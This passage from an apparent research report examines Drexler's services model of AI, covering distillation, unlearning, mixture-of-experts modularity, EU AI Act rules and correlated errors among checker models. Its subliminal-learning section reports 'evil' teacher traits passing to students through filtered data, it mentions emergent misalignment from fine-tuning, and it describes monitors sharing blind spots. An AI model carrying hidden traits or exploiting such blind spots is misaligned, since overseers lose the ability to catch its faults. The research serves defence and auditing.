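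A developer normally has no such ideal model, so the researchers also used ordinary unlearning, which suppresses an ability in a finished model. They distilled the suppressed model into a new network with random weights, which relearned Korean much more slowly than the suppressed model did. The same was true when they suppressed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction. The new network learned from the suppressed model's answers, which reflected what that model still did but did not transfer the traces of the ability hidden in its weights.

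Starting from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N.$$

The starting weights are a mixture of the suppressed model's weights and random noise *N*, scaled by β. A larger α, the noise's share of the mixture, destroys more of the old network, so the removal is more durable but the repair takes more computation. At its strongest setting, the method matched the durability of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60–80% of the computation. It also made removal more durable in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, tested on questions related to biological weapons and hacking, but the model's general knowledge score fell by about 5%. The researchers suspect they used too little data to repair the model.

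A developer who already plans to distill a large model to save money could suppress a dangerous ability first at little extra cost. But the method works best when the student starts untrained, and the small models that companies specialize are usually already pretrained. A student that starts as a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model has whatever knowledge Qwen acquired in pretraining, even if the teacher's outputs never include it.

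The closest thing to Drexler's translator would be a new network trained only on translations written by a general model. It would probably have the limited competence he described, and the general model could write as many sentence pairs as the company would pay for.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A teacher can also pass on traits that its answers don't visibly contain. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers tell the teacher that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a student on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it may say cats.

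Cloud and colleagues found that this worked when teacher and student shared a base model. They argued that two networks with the same starting weights respond to training in related ways, so training the student to copy the teacher's numbers moves its weights in the same direction as the teacher's. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) similarly argues that the student can pick up a love of cats from odd patterns in the numbers only if its own network connects the two in the same way as the teacher's.

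A shared base model now looks like a large advantage for this kind of transfer, though not a requirement. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, repeated the number experiment with many versions of Pythia, a small open model. They counted a run as a success if the student showed a stronger preference for the animal than every student in a control group.

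| What the teacher's and student's base models shared | Successful runs | Median rise in preference in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35 percentage points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6 |
| Order of the training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 2 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Preferences also passed between models of different sizes and designs. With on-policy distillation, sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage, and a liking for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. This is easier to explain than the result with numbers, because the student is trained on the teacher's probability for every token, including "bear", even where the text never mentions bears. Much as with the missing 3s, the probabilities carry information that the text leaves out. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the training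 loss, most of the transfer disappeared.

The effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a student that named the wolf as its favourite in 50% of answers when the test used the same system prompt as the training, but in only 13% when they left that prompt out. The untrained model named it in 9%. The effect vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights instead of an adapter, although Tang and colleagues did produce it with full fine-tuning in a smaller model. Most of this work concerns favourite animals, which are easy to measure and harmless.

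Dong and colleagues gave a teacher model an "evil" system prompt, had it produce data unrelated to that prompt, and filtered out any explicit signs of it. AI judges rated 11% of answers unsafe from a student trained on 10,000 of the teacher's examples and 34% from one trained on 40,000, compared with 2% from a control student. In another experiment, students got better at mathematics by training only on numbers from a teacher that had practised mathematics, so this kind of training can pass on abilities too. A company that checks a small pilot dataset and then trains on a much larger one may miss effects that appear only with the full dataset.

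A company can reduce the risk by choosing a student from a different model family than the teacher, at least if the student trains only on the teacher's written answers. It should also test the student on subjects outside its task, after training it at full scale. These precautions matter more for a distilled translator than for the complaint sorter, though even the sorter could inherit a hidden bias against certain passengers.

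## Mixture-of-experts models and internal modularity

Distillation produces specialists outside a general model. Many general models also contain parts called experts, so some of the division of labour that Drexler forecast might survive inside a single network. Drexler made this point himself in 2019. He cited a Google translation system with thousands of small experts as a striking example of specialization that emerges "spontaneously", since nobody had specified how to divide the work among them.

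Engineers call this design a mixture of experts. The idea dates from the early 1990s, and Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, introduced the version that Drexler cited. They wanted to make networks much larger without greatly increasing the computation needed to run them.

### How one layer works

In an ordinary language model, every token passes through nearly all the weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many small networks (the experts) and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

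Suppose a layer has four experts and uses two per token, and the token is "late" in a complaint to the railway company. When the token reaches this layer, the model represents it as a list of numbers, *x*.

1. The router multiplies *x* by its own weights to get a score for each expert, say 2.1, 0.3, 1.0 and −0.5.
2. It keeps the two highest scores, 2.1 and 1.0. Experts 2 and 4 do no work on this token.
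3. It turns the remaining scores into shares that add up to 1. Expert 1 gets 0.75 and expert 3 gets 0.25.
4. Both experts process *x*, and the layer adds their outputs in those proportions. If the first number in expert 1's output is 4 and the first in expert 3's is 8, the layer's first number is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 5.

In symbols, the layer's output is

$$y = \sum_i g_i(x)\,E_i(x),$$

where E<sub>i</sub>(x) is the output of expert *i* and g<sub>i</sub>(x) is its share, which is zero for every expert the router leaves out. The next such layer has its own router and experts, and the next token may go to different ones, so no single expert handles the whole complaint.

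The router and the experts learn together, which causes a problem. An expert that receives more tokens early on improves faster, so the router sends it even more. Shazeer and colleagues countered this partly by adding a penalty to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{balance}} = w \left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of the experts' total shares}}{\text{mean of the experts' total shares}}\right)^2.$$

The totals cover one batch of text, and *w* sets the strength of the penalty. The squared term is 0 if four experts have totals of 25 each, and 1.08 if the totals are 70, 10, 10 and 10. In one experiment, the busiest expert received 17.8 times the average load without balancing. This penalty reduced that to about 1.5 times, and the model also predicted text better.

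Command A+, an open model that Cohere released in 2026, has 128 experts in each of these layers. It uses eight of them for each token, plus one that processes every token. About 25 billion of its 218 billion parameters are active for any one token. There are more than a trillion ways to choose eight experts from 128, so a single expert is a much smaller unit than a service.

### What the experts specialize in

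In Google's mixture-of-experts translation model, one of the 2,048 experts responded to the word "a" in phrases such as "plays a central", and another to words about speed, such as "rapidly" and "swiftly". These specialties are much odder than the subjects, such as chemistry or history, that the word "expert" suggests.

Later measurements also showed that routing often depends on the form of words. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) grouped the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 documents by which experts the router favoured. In a standard model, this produced groups such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles, and each document's tokens were scattered across many groups. The paper also compared 24 subject areas, using 20 million documents, and found that expert use was similar for most pairs, with a cosine similarity above 0.6.

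Word form doesn't explain everything. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) compared the same tokens across 18 groups of text and found that they activated different neurons in different subjects. The experts containing those neurons served several subjects, so some of the specialization by subject happens inside experts rather than between them. But only 6 to 11 kinds of token appeared in all 18 groups, so the test covered a small part of the text. Position may also matter. *What Gets Activated* (2026) examined where in a sentence tokens activate certain influential experts, and suggested that the pattern may reflect left-to-right reading or the importance of opening words.

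Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, tested directly whether each expert has one subject. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations down into features that people can often describe. For each expert, they found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it, and assigned each feature to one of about 50 groups by meaning. An expert with a single subject would have all 20 features in one group. On average, each expert's features fell into 11.3 groups in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, another open model. Random assignment would give about 16.6, so the experts had weak themes at best.

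Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons for this. Unrelated subjects rarely appear in the same text, so they can share an expert without interfering with each other. The balancing penalty may also discourage experts from specializing in a single subject. If a developer computes it over a few documents at a time, and those documents are all about medicine, the penalty pushes the router to spread the medical text across every expert.

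Developers have moved from about eight experts per layer, as in the 2024 model Mixtral, to 128 or 256 smaller ones. Smaller experts can specialize more narrowly, but often in operations that occur in many subjects. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that experts in OLMoE's late layers mostly do small tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX.

Groups of small experts sometimes correspond to a broad category of text, such as language. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, measured how much the most-used experts overlapped for different kinds of text, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a Qwen model with 128 experts per layer, the overlap was 0.60 between two languages but only 0.19 between a language and a task. In Command A+, which also has 128, the figures were 0.49 and 0.40. Having more experts makes this separation possible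 but doesn't guarantee it.

### Four tests for a replaceable part

Drexler did not claim that specialization inside a network would make it safe. He expected developers to divide up expertise for efficiency, "not to restrict the capabilities of any part". For parts of a model to replace separate services, people would have to be able to do four things:

1. name a part, by saying what work it does;
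2. test it alone;
3. remove it, and lose that work but little else;
4. swap it for a better version without retraining the rest.

A separate translation program passes all four tests. The experts in a standard model mostly fail them.

Lasy and colleagues made some progress on naming experts by writing a description of each one in gpt-oss-20b and testing how well a language model could use it to predict the router's choices. Their descriptions scored 0.49, compared with 0.30 for descriptions based only on which tokens each expert received. But a description that lists a dozen unrelated features hardly works as a name. Heavy use is also a poor guide to an expert's importance, since switching off up to 32 of the most widely shared experts in Command A+ lowered its score on a general test by only about 11 points.

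Testing an expert on its own makes little sense, because its inputs and outputs are lists of numbers that have no meaning outside the network. Researchers can instead run the model with only the experts most relevant to a subject. When Wang and colleagues tried this with a standard model, its scores on subject tests fell by about 10 points when it kept a quarter of its experts and 15 points when it kept an eighth.

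The best evidence on removing experts comes from Salomone and colleagues. For each of six kinds of text, they chose the 16 experts in Command A+ most associated with it, and they recorded their predictions before switching off any experts. A group counted as a module if removing it did more damage than removing 16 random experts and the worst side effect was at most a third of the intended effect. The table shows how much removal raised the model's average next-token prediction loss.

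| Experts switched off | Rise on their own kind of text | Rise needed to beat random experts | Largest rise on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | – |

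Only the Arabic group passed once the researchers allowed for uncertainty in the measurements. Mathematics looks less separate on problem-solving tests than it does in the table. Removing the mathematics experts lowered scores by 16 points in mathematics and 11 on general questions, though those tests had only 25 and 80 questions. Even the Arabic group was not entirely separate, since a rise of 0.43 means that the model's perplexity in English, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, increased by about half. Arabic may also be an easy case because its script and vocabulary are distinctive, and the results describe only one model.

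Swapping experts between models is difficult because each expert is trained together with the router and other parts of its own model. An expert from another model would receive inputs it was not trained to use.

### Experts trained on separate data

Several projects have tried to build models that pass these tests. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes one designed for organizations that want to contribute to a model without handing over their data. Each organization starts with a copy of the same public 7-billion-parameter model, adds one expert, and trains only that expert and its part of the router.

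Each new expert learns to work with the same fixed model, so experts that different organizations trained separately also work fairly well together. Without this training, the combined model's average score fell from 46.7 to 38.8, which shows how hard it is to swap in experts that have not learned to work with a shared model. When Shi and colleagues removed the expert trained on news, the model got worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks changed little.

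With four experts and some final tuning of the router, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8. A model trained on all the data together scored 51.5 but needed twice the computation. Joint training with the same computation as FlexOlmo and half the data scored 46.3. Training the experts separately therefore lowered the average score by about four points compared with joint training on the same data, but didn't lower it compared with joint training using the same computation. FlexOlmo was worse at code than both jointly trained models. It also loses much of the computation that mixture-of-experts models usually save when running, because the full version uses four of its eight experts at a time, with 20 billion of its 37 billion parameters active.

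Removing an expert from FlexOlmo removes what a dataset contributed, but it may not remove the corresponding ability, because the public model retains what it learned from public text. An expert's name can also be misleading, since training on mathematics alone raised the score on a set of varied reasoning problems from 35.6 to 45.4.

*Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) tests swapping more directly, using experts trained separately in the later stages. Replacing a code expert with one trained on newer data and with reinforcement learning raised the code score by 16.5 points. A similar upgrade to the mathematics expert added 13 points. Scores in other fields barely changed, and only the new expert and the router needed training.

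Removing a specialist completely is harder if other parts of the model also came from the specialists. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) describes a method that assembles a model from existing specialists and averages their remaining weights. After removing a specialist, a developer can keep that average, but the paper advises this only when the removal doesn't need to be perfect.

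### Groups that form during pretraining

FlexOlmo needs people to divide the data in advance. Wang and colleagues avoided this in EMO by using document boundaries. During training, all the tokens in a document must choose their experts from the same pool, such as 32 out of 128, but different documents may use different pools. The researchers also computed the balancing penalty over many documents, so that it didn't force the tokens in each document to spread out across the experts.

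The resulting groups matched topics such as health, US politics and film reviews. EMO has 14 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active. It lost about 1 point on subject tests when using only the most relevant quarter of its experts, and about 3 points when using an eighth. Its developers say the full model matches a standard one, but it scored 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on four of five sets of tests and 0.4 points higher on the fifth.

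They also took out a group of 32 experts, trained it further and put it back. The full model improved, but not as much as the group had on its own.

EMO's results show that a small group of experts is enough to handle a subject. Removing that group works as a safeguard only if the remaining experts can't handle the subject, which the results don't show. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers could switch off the experts for gambling or adult content in a children's app, but present this as future work.

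### Confining a skill to chosen weights

Other researchers start with the skill they want to be able to remove. In gradient routing, a developer trains the model so that text about a chosen subject mainly changes a chosen set of weights, which the developer can later delete. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) used an early version to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, and reports that the finished model was only about as good as one trained on loosely filtered data was a fifth of the way through training. The paper's own variant gave a better trade-off between removing the chosen knowledge and keeping the rest.

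*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea for models that serve different users. The model has an always-on core and one small module each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Labels on the training text determine which module to use, so the model has no router. Text about virology always updates the virology module but updates the core only half the time. The four modules can be on or off in 16 combinations, so one training run produces 16 versions of the model, whereas data filtering would require a separate run for each.

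Roland and colleagues measured the loss in performance by estimating how much ordinary training would give the same result. In an experiment with children's stories, the core performed like a standard model with 94% of the training, compared with 96% for filtering. In another experiment, with up to 20 removable topics, the core stayed at around 88%. The method did best when half the training text had no labels. After removal, the model performed on the unwanted subjects like a standard model with 60% of the training, compared with 85% for a filtered model.

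This comes close to giving each service limited competence while using one base model. A school's tutoring service could run without the virology module, while a vaccine laboratory's service could include it. But as with data filtering, the limits cover only subjects chosen before training. The largest model in the study had 5 billion parameters, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation would survive the training that turns a model into an assistant.

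Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to move dangerous knowledge that models had already learned into parts that could be deleted. For biological weapons, they copied the eight experts in each layer that were used most for text on the subject, relative to general text. They trained the model so that this text changed only the copies, and added penalties that steered the text towards the copies. They then deleted the copies and used a conventional unlearning method to suppress the dangerous knowledge that remained elsewhere.

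In a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, accuracy on multiple-choice questions related to biological weapons fell from 83.2% to 32.4% (guessing would give 25%). Putting the copies back raised it to 80.8%, so they contained much of the knowledge. But some of the knowledge was also stored elsewhere. In another model, Intern-S2, deleting the copies reduced accuracy only from 79.4% to 64.3%, and the unlearning step brought it down to 29.6%.

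The Qwen model's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 82.4% to 77.2% over the whole process. Across the study's three models, most of the loss in broad knowledge was in biology and health. Removing hacking knowledge from a Gemma model cut its score on mathematics problems from 71.4% to 53.6%, although further training brought it back to 69.9%.

The removal held up better under further fine-tuning than conventional unlearning did. After the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning, the Qwen model's accuracy on the weapons questions rose from 32.4% to 42.8%, while accuracy with the best conventional method rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. But Jin and colleagues deleted the removable experts only after fine-tuning, so those experts could absorb any dangerous knowledge that came back. Somebody who downloads the public version would fine-tune it without those experts, and this comparison doesn't show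 how well the removal would hold up in that case.

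## Many services on one base model: auditing and shared failure

When thousands of services run on one base model, an inspector who examines that model learns something about all of them, but a fault the inspector misses can affect all of them. Both effects matter to Drexler's case for safety because he recommended building from well-tested parts and relied on separate systems to catch one another's mistakes.

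### One examination for many products

Drexler wrote that engineers could test each component of a system separately, test the whole system, and reuse stable components in new products. Base models are now the most widely reused components in AI. If a thorough examination of a base model costs $2 million and 2,000 products share the model, the cost is $1,000 per product, far less than any one maker would have to spend to do the same work.

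Auditing shared base models is especially useful for a small regulator. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the European Union's unit for evaluating models has 36 staff. They could study a handful of models closely, but not thousands of products.

Drexler's examples of reusable components were systems for vision, motion planning and language understanding, and a tester knows roughly what each should do. A general model has no single job to test. Developers also replace their models often, and each replacement needs a new examination.

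### What EU law requires of models and products

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for AI systems, which are the products people use. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses "systemic risk", meaning that its failures could harm the EU as a whole. Its developer can contest this, and the Commission can give models below that threshold the same classification.

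A system's risk category depends on its use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan as high-risk. The railway company's complaint sorter probably isn't high-risk, even if it runs on the same weights as a CV sorter.

| Who | Main duties | When the rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of any general-purpose model | Keep technical documents for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model, respect copyright, publish a summary of the training data | Since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
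| Developer of a model with systemic risk | All of the above, plus notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and prevent theft | As above |
| Maker of a high-risk system | Manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight | From December 2027, or August 2028 for systems inside regulated products |

Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence can skip some of the documents, unless the model poses systemic risk. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

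The EU recently postponed its rules for high-risk systems, but its rules for models went ahead, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents and access to a model, order corrections, and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For another year, then, the EU can inspect the model a CV sorter is built on but can't enforce the high-risk rules on the CV sorter itself. Its bans on certain practices and its transparency rules already apply to products.

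A company that makes both the model and the product has the duties that apply to each, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* notes. Since July 2026 the Commission's AI Office has had sole responsibility for overseeing such products, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. That makes sense for auditing, because one office can trace a fault from the model's weights to the user.

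### When modifying a model brings new duties

A company that modifies someone else's model can acquire the duties of a model developer, but this should be rare. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the modification must significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third as much computation as training the original model.

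Customers often can't find out how much computation training the original model took. When they can't, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives the limit as a third of 10<sup>23</sup> operations, or a third of 10<sup>25</sup> if the original model poses systemic risk. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token. If the railway company fine-tunes a model of 7 billion weights on two thousand complaints of 200 tokens each, going through them three times, it uses about 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations. The lower limit is more than 600,000 times that. A company that exceeded the limit would have to document only its own changes and the new training data.

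A company also takes on the developer's duties, even for a model it hasn't changed, if it puts the model into a product in the EU after the developer has explicitly ruled out use there.

Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, writes that a company takes on a system provider's obligations if it rebrands, substantially modifies or repurposes someone else's system for a high-risk use. This test for products does not depend on computation. A railway company that bought a complaint sorter and started ranking job applicants with it would take on those obligations even if it left the model's weights unchanged.

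The amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much its behaviour changes. The fine-tuning on insecure code that Betley and colleagues used to cause emergent misalignment would have taken far less than a third of the computation used to train the original model. The Commission could still argue that such a change was significant, since the one-third test is only indicative and the Commission's guidelines aren't legally binding. But a company that fine-tunes a model will normally assume that the developer's examination still covers it, even though the developer examined the model before it was fine-tuned.

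### What an examination of the model misses

An examiner who has only the base model can test what it knows, how easily people can misuse it, and whether it has general tendencies such as giving in to users. Fairness in hiring is harder to test this way because it depends on the instructions the employer wrote, which parts of each CV the software passes to the model, how many applicants it rejects, and whether a person reads the rejected CVs.

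The examiner also can't tell which tools and permissions a product will have. A company that fine-tunes the model may add the kind of hidden fault that Dubiński and colleagues found, which appears only on inputs that resemble training data the examiner has never seen.

Model developers must give their customers documents that describe the model's intended tasks, its technical requirements and the kind of data it was trained on. A company can use these documents to decide what to test, but it still has to test its own product.

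### Two checkers with the same blind spot

Drexler pointed out that engineers rarely trust a single check on a complex design. They compare rival proposals, ask for outside reviews and have one team attack what another has built. He wrote that each of these methods "implicitly depends on the availability of independent contributors".

Drexler's section on collusion is about systems that might deceive people on purpose. He argued that, with the right design, adding more untrustworthy systems could make the whole safer. But two critics built on the same model can fail together without colluding, because they may overlook the same things.

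Suppose each of two checkers misses a share *p* of faults, and *r* is the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

$$p^2 + r\,p(1-p).$$

The first term is the share of faults both checkers would miss if they were independent, and the second is the extra share they both miss because of the correlation. If each checker misses 10% of faults, two independent checkers both miss 0.1² = 1%. With a correlation of 0.5, they both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%, so adding the second checker cuts missed faults by a little under half instead of by 90%.

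Adding checkers may not help much. One simple way to get a correlation of *r* is for all the checkers to behave as one on a share *r* of the faults and independently on the rest. Then *n* checkers all miss

$$r\,p + (1-r)\,p^n.$$

| Correlation between misses | Missed by two checkers | Missed by ten checkers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | almost none |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 8% |
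| 1 | 10% | 10% |

When two checkers have a correlation of 0.5, adding eight more of the same kind removes only another half a percentage point. Other patterns of correlation would give different figures, but *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) finds a similar limit with a more general statistical model. It suggests choosing models for a group partly by how their errors overlap, not by accuracy alone.

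So Drexler's claim about adding untrustworthy systems holds only if they fail in different ways. How different are today's models?

### How often models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, the rates were 42% and 13%.

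Having the same developer raised agreement between models by only 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second, where sharing a network design added 8 points. Models from different companies therefore still showed most of the agreement. Agreement was higher when both models were more accurate.

These figures can't be used directly in the formula, because they measure whether two models make the same mistake, not how often both fail on the same question. Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others, for people as well as models. And where the official answer is mistaken, good models will tend to agree on the correct answer and be marked wrong, which could explain part of why agreement rises with accuracy.

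Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure closer to *r*. They started from an existing one called error consistency:

$$\frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here *c*<sub>obs</sub> is how often two models are both right or both wrong, and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is how often that would happen by chance. Two models with 90% accuracy would match on 82% of questions if their errors were independent. If they match on 91%, the measure is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. For equally accurate models, the measure equals the *r* in the formula above. Goel and colleagues refined it to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to take the models' confidence into account.

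They then sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups made mistakes that were more alike. Like Kim and colleagues, they used multiple-choice tests and models that are now old, so the trend may not have continued.

They also found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. A large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. The Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the test, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

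Newer studies suggest that the problem persists, though they are less conclusive than they look.

- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. But weak models can outvote a strong one even if their errors are unrelated.
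- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. Part of this comes from the questions. Two forecasters who answer "50%" every time will have perfectly correlated errors, whatever they know.

A second model can still be useful. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts written by Claude. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. The study was small and run by one researcher, who had to exclude some of the records.

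The same errors can also add up across companies that aren't trying to check one another. Kim and colleagues simulated employers that each interview the quarter of applicants a language model ranks highest. If 20 employers chose independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, though some of them were presumably unsuited to the job. If every employer used the same model for the same job description, 75% would get none. Using different models therefore helped a great deal, even though their errors were correlated. In a version where each employer could hire only one person, sharing a model helped some applicants, because those who got offers had more to choose from.

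### Related models under different names

A company that wants two independent checkers should at least avoid using two versions of one model. Kim and colleagues found that when a Llama model for images and text and a related text-only Llama model were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, compared with an average of 60% across pairs of models.

That relationship was public, but others may not be. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the roughly 3,100 questions that both missed, differing on only about four. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. This agreement alone doesn't prove there is one, but a buyer who used one model to check the other would have gained almost nothing.

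Family trees of public models, such as those on Hugging Face, depend largely on what developers say about where their models came from. Comparing models' errors is a useful second method because it needs only their answers. Leaderboards already collect those answers, and Kim and colleagues urge them to publish error correlations as well as scores.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

A shared model can also become unavailable. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's foreign employees (Chen, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*, 2026). Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone (AsiaOne, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, 2026). Both models became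 available again on 1 July.

AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) adds that the order arrived on Friday afternoon and that Anthropic had complied by that evening. The company said the government had not specified its security concerns. A customer could hardly have prepared for the shutdown, and more careful testing of the model would not have revealed the risk.

Timing probably limited the damage to other companies' services. Anthropic had released Fable 5 widely only that week, and access to Mythos 5 was tightly restricted. Few companies could have rebuilt an important product around either model in a few days, and the order did not cover Anthropic's older models. The case is therefore good evidence of how quickly a base model can disappear, but it shows little about what would happen if one disappeared after a year of heavy use.

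### How easily customers can switch

The usual reply is that customers can switch suppliers. Some products make this easy, including the nine agents in Staufer and colleagues' index that let customers choose a model provider.

A customer that is free to switch models may still find it difficult. The railway company could switch its complaint sorter quickly, because it can run its labelled complaints through a new model and count the mistakes. A company whose agent uses dozens of tools would have to revise the agent's instructions, test long sequences of actions again, and redo any fine-tuning. A customer that needs the best model may find no equivalent and have to wait or accept a weaker one.

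A backup supplier is still valuable, and the formula for two checkers shows how much its value depends on the suppliers' independence. If each supplier is unavailable 1% of the time, a company with one supplier loses service for about three and a half days a year. With two independent suppliers, it loses service for less than an hour. If their failures have a correlation of just 0.1, perhaps because they rent the same data centres or because customers switching from one during an outage overload the other, it loses service for about nine and a half hours.

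Switching base models helps with failures that people notice. A hidden fault gives customers no reason to switch, and if they switch for another reason, the next model may have the same fault. The railway company could run a sample of complaints through a second developer's model and have someone read every complaint the two models disagree on. To catch mistakes that both models make, someone would also need to read a random sample of the complaints they agree on.
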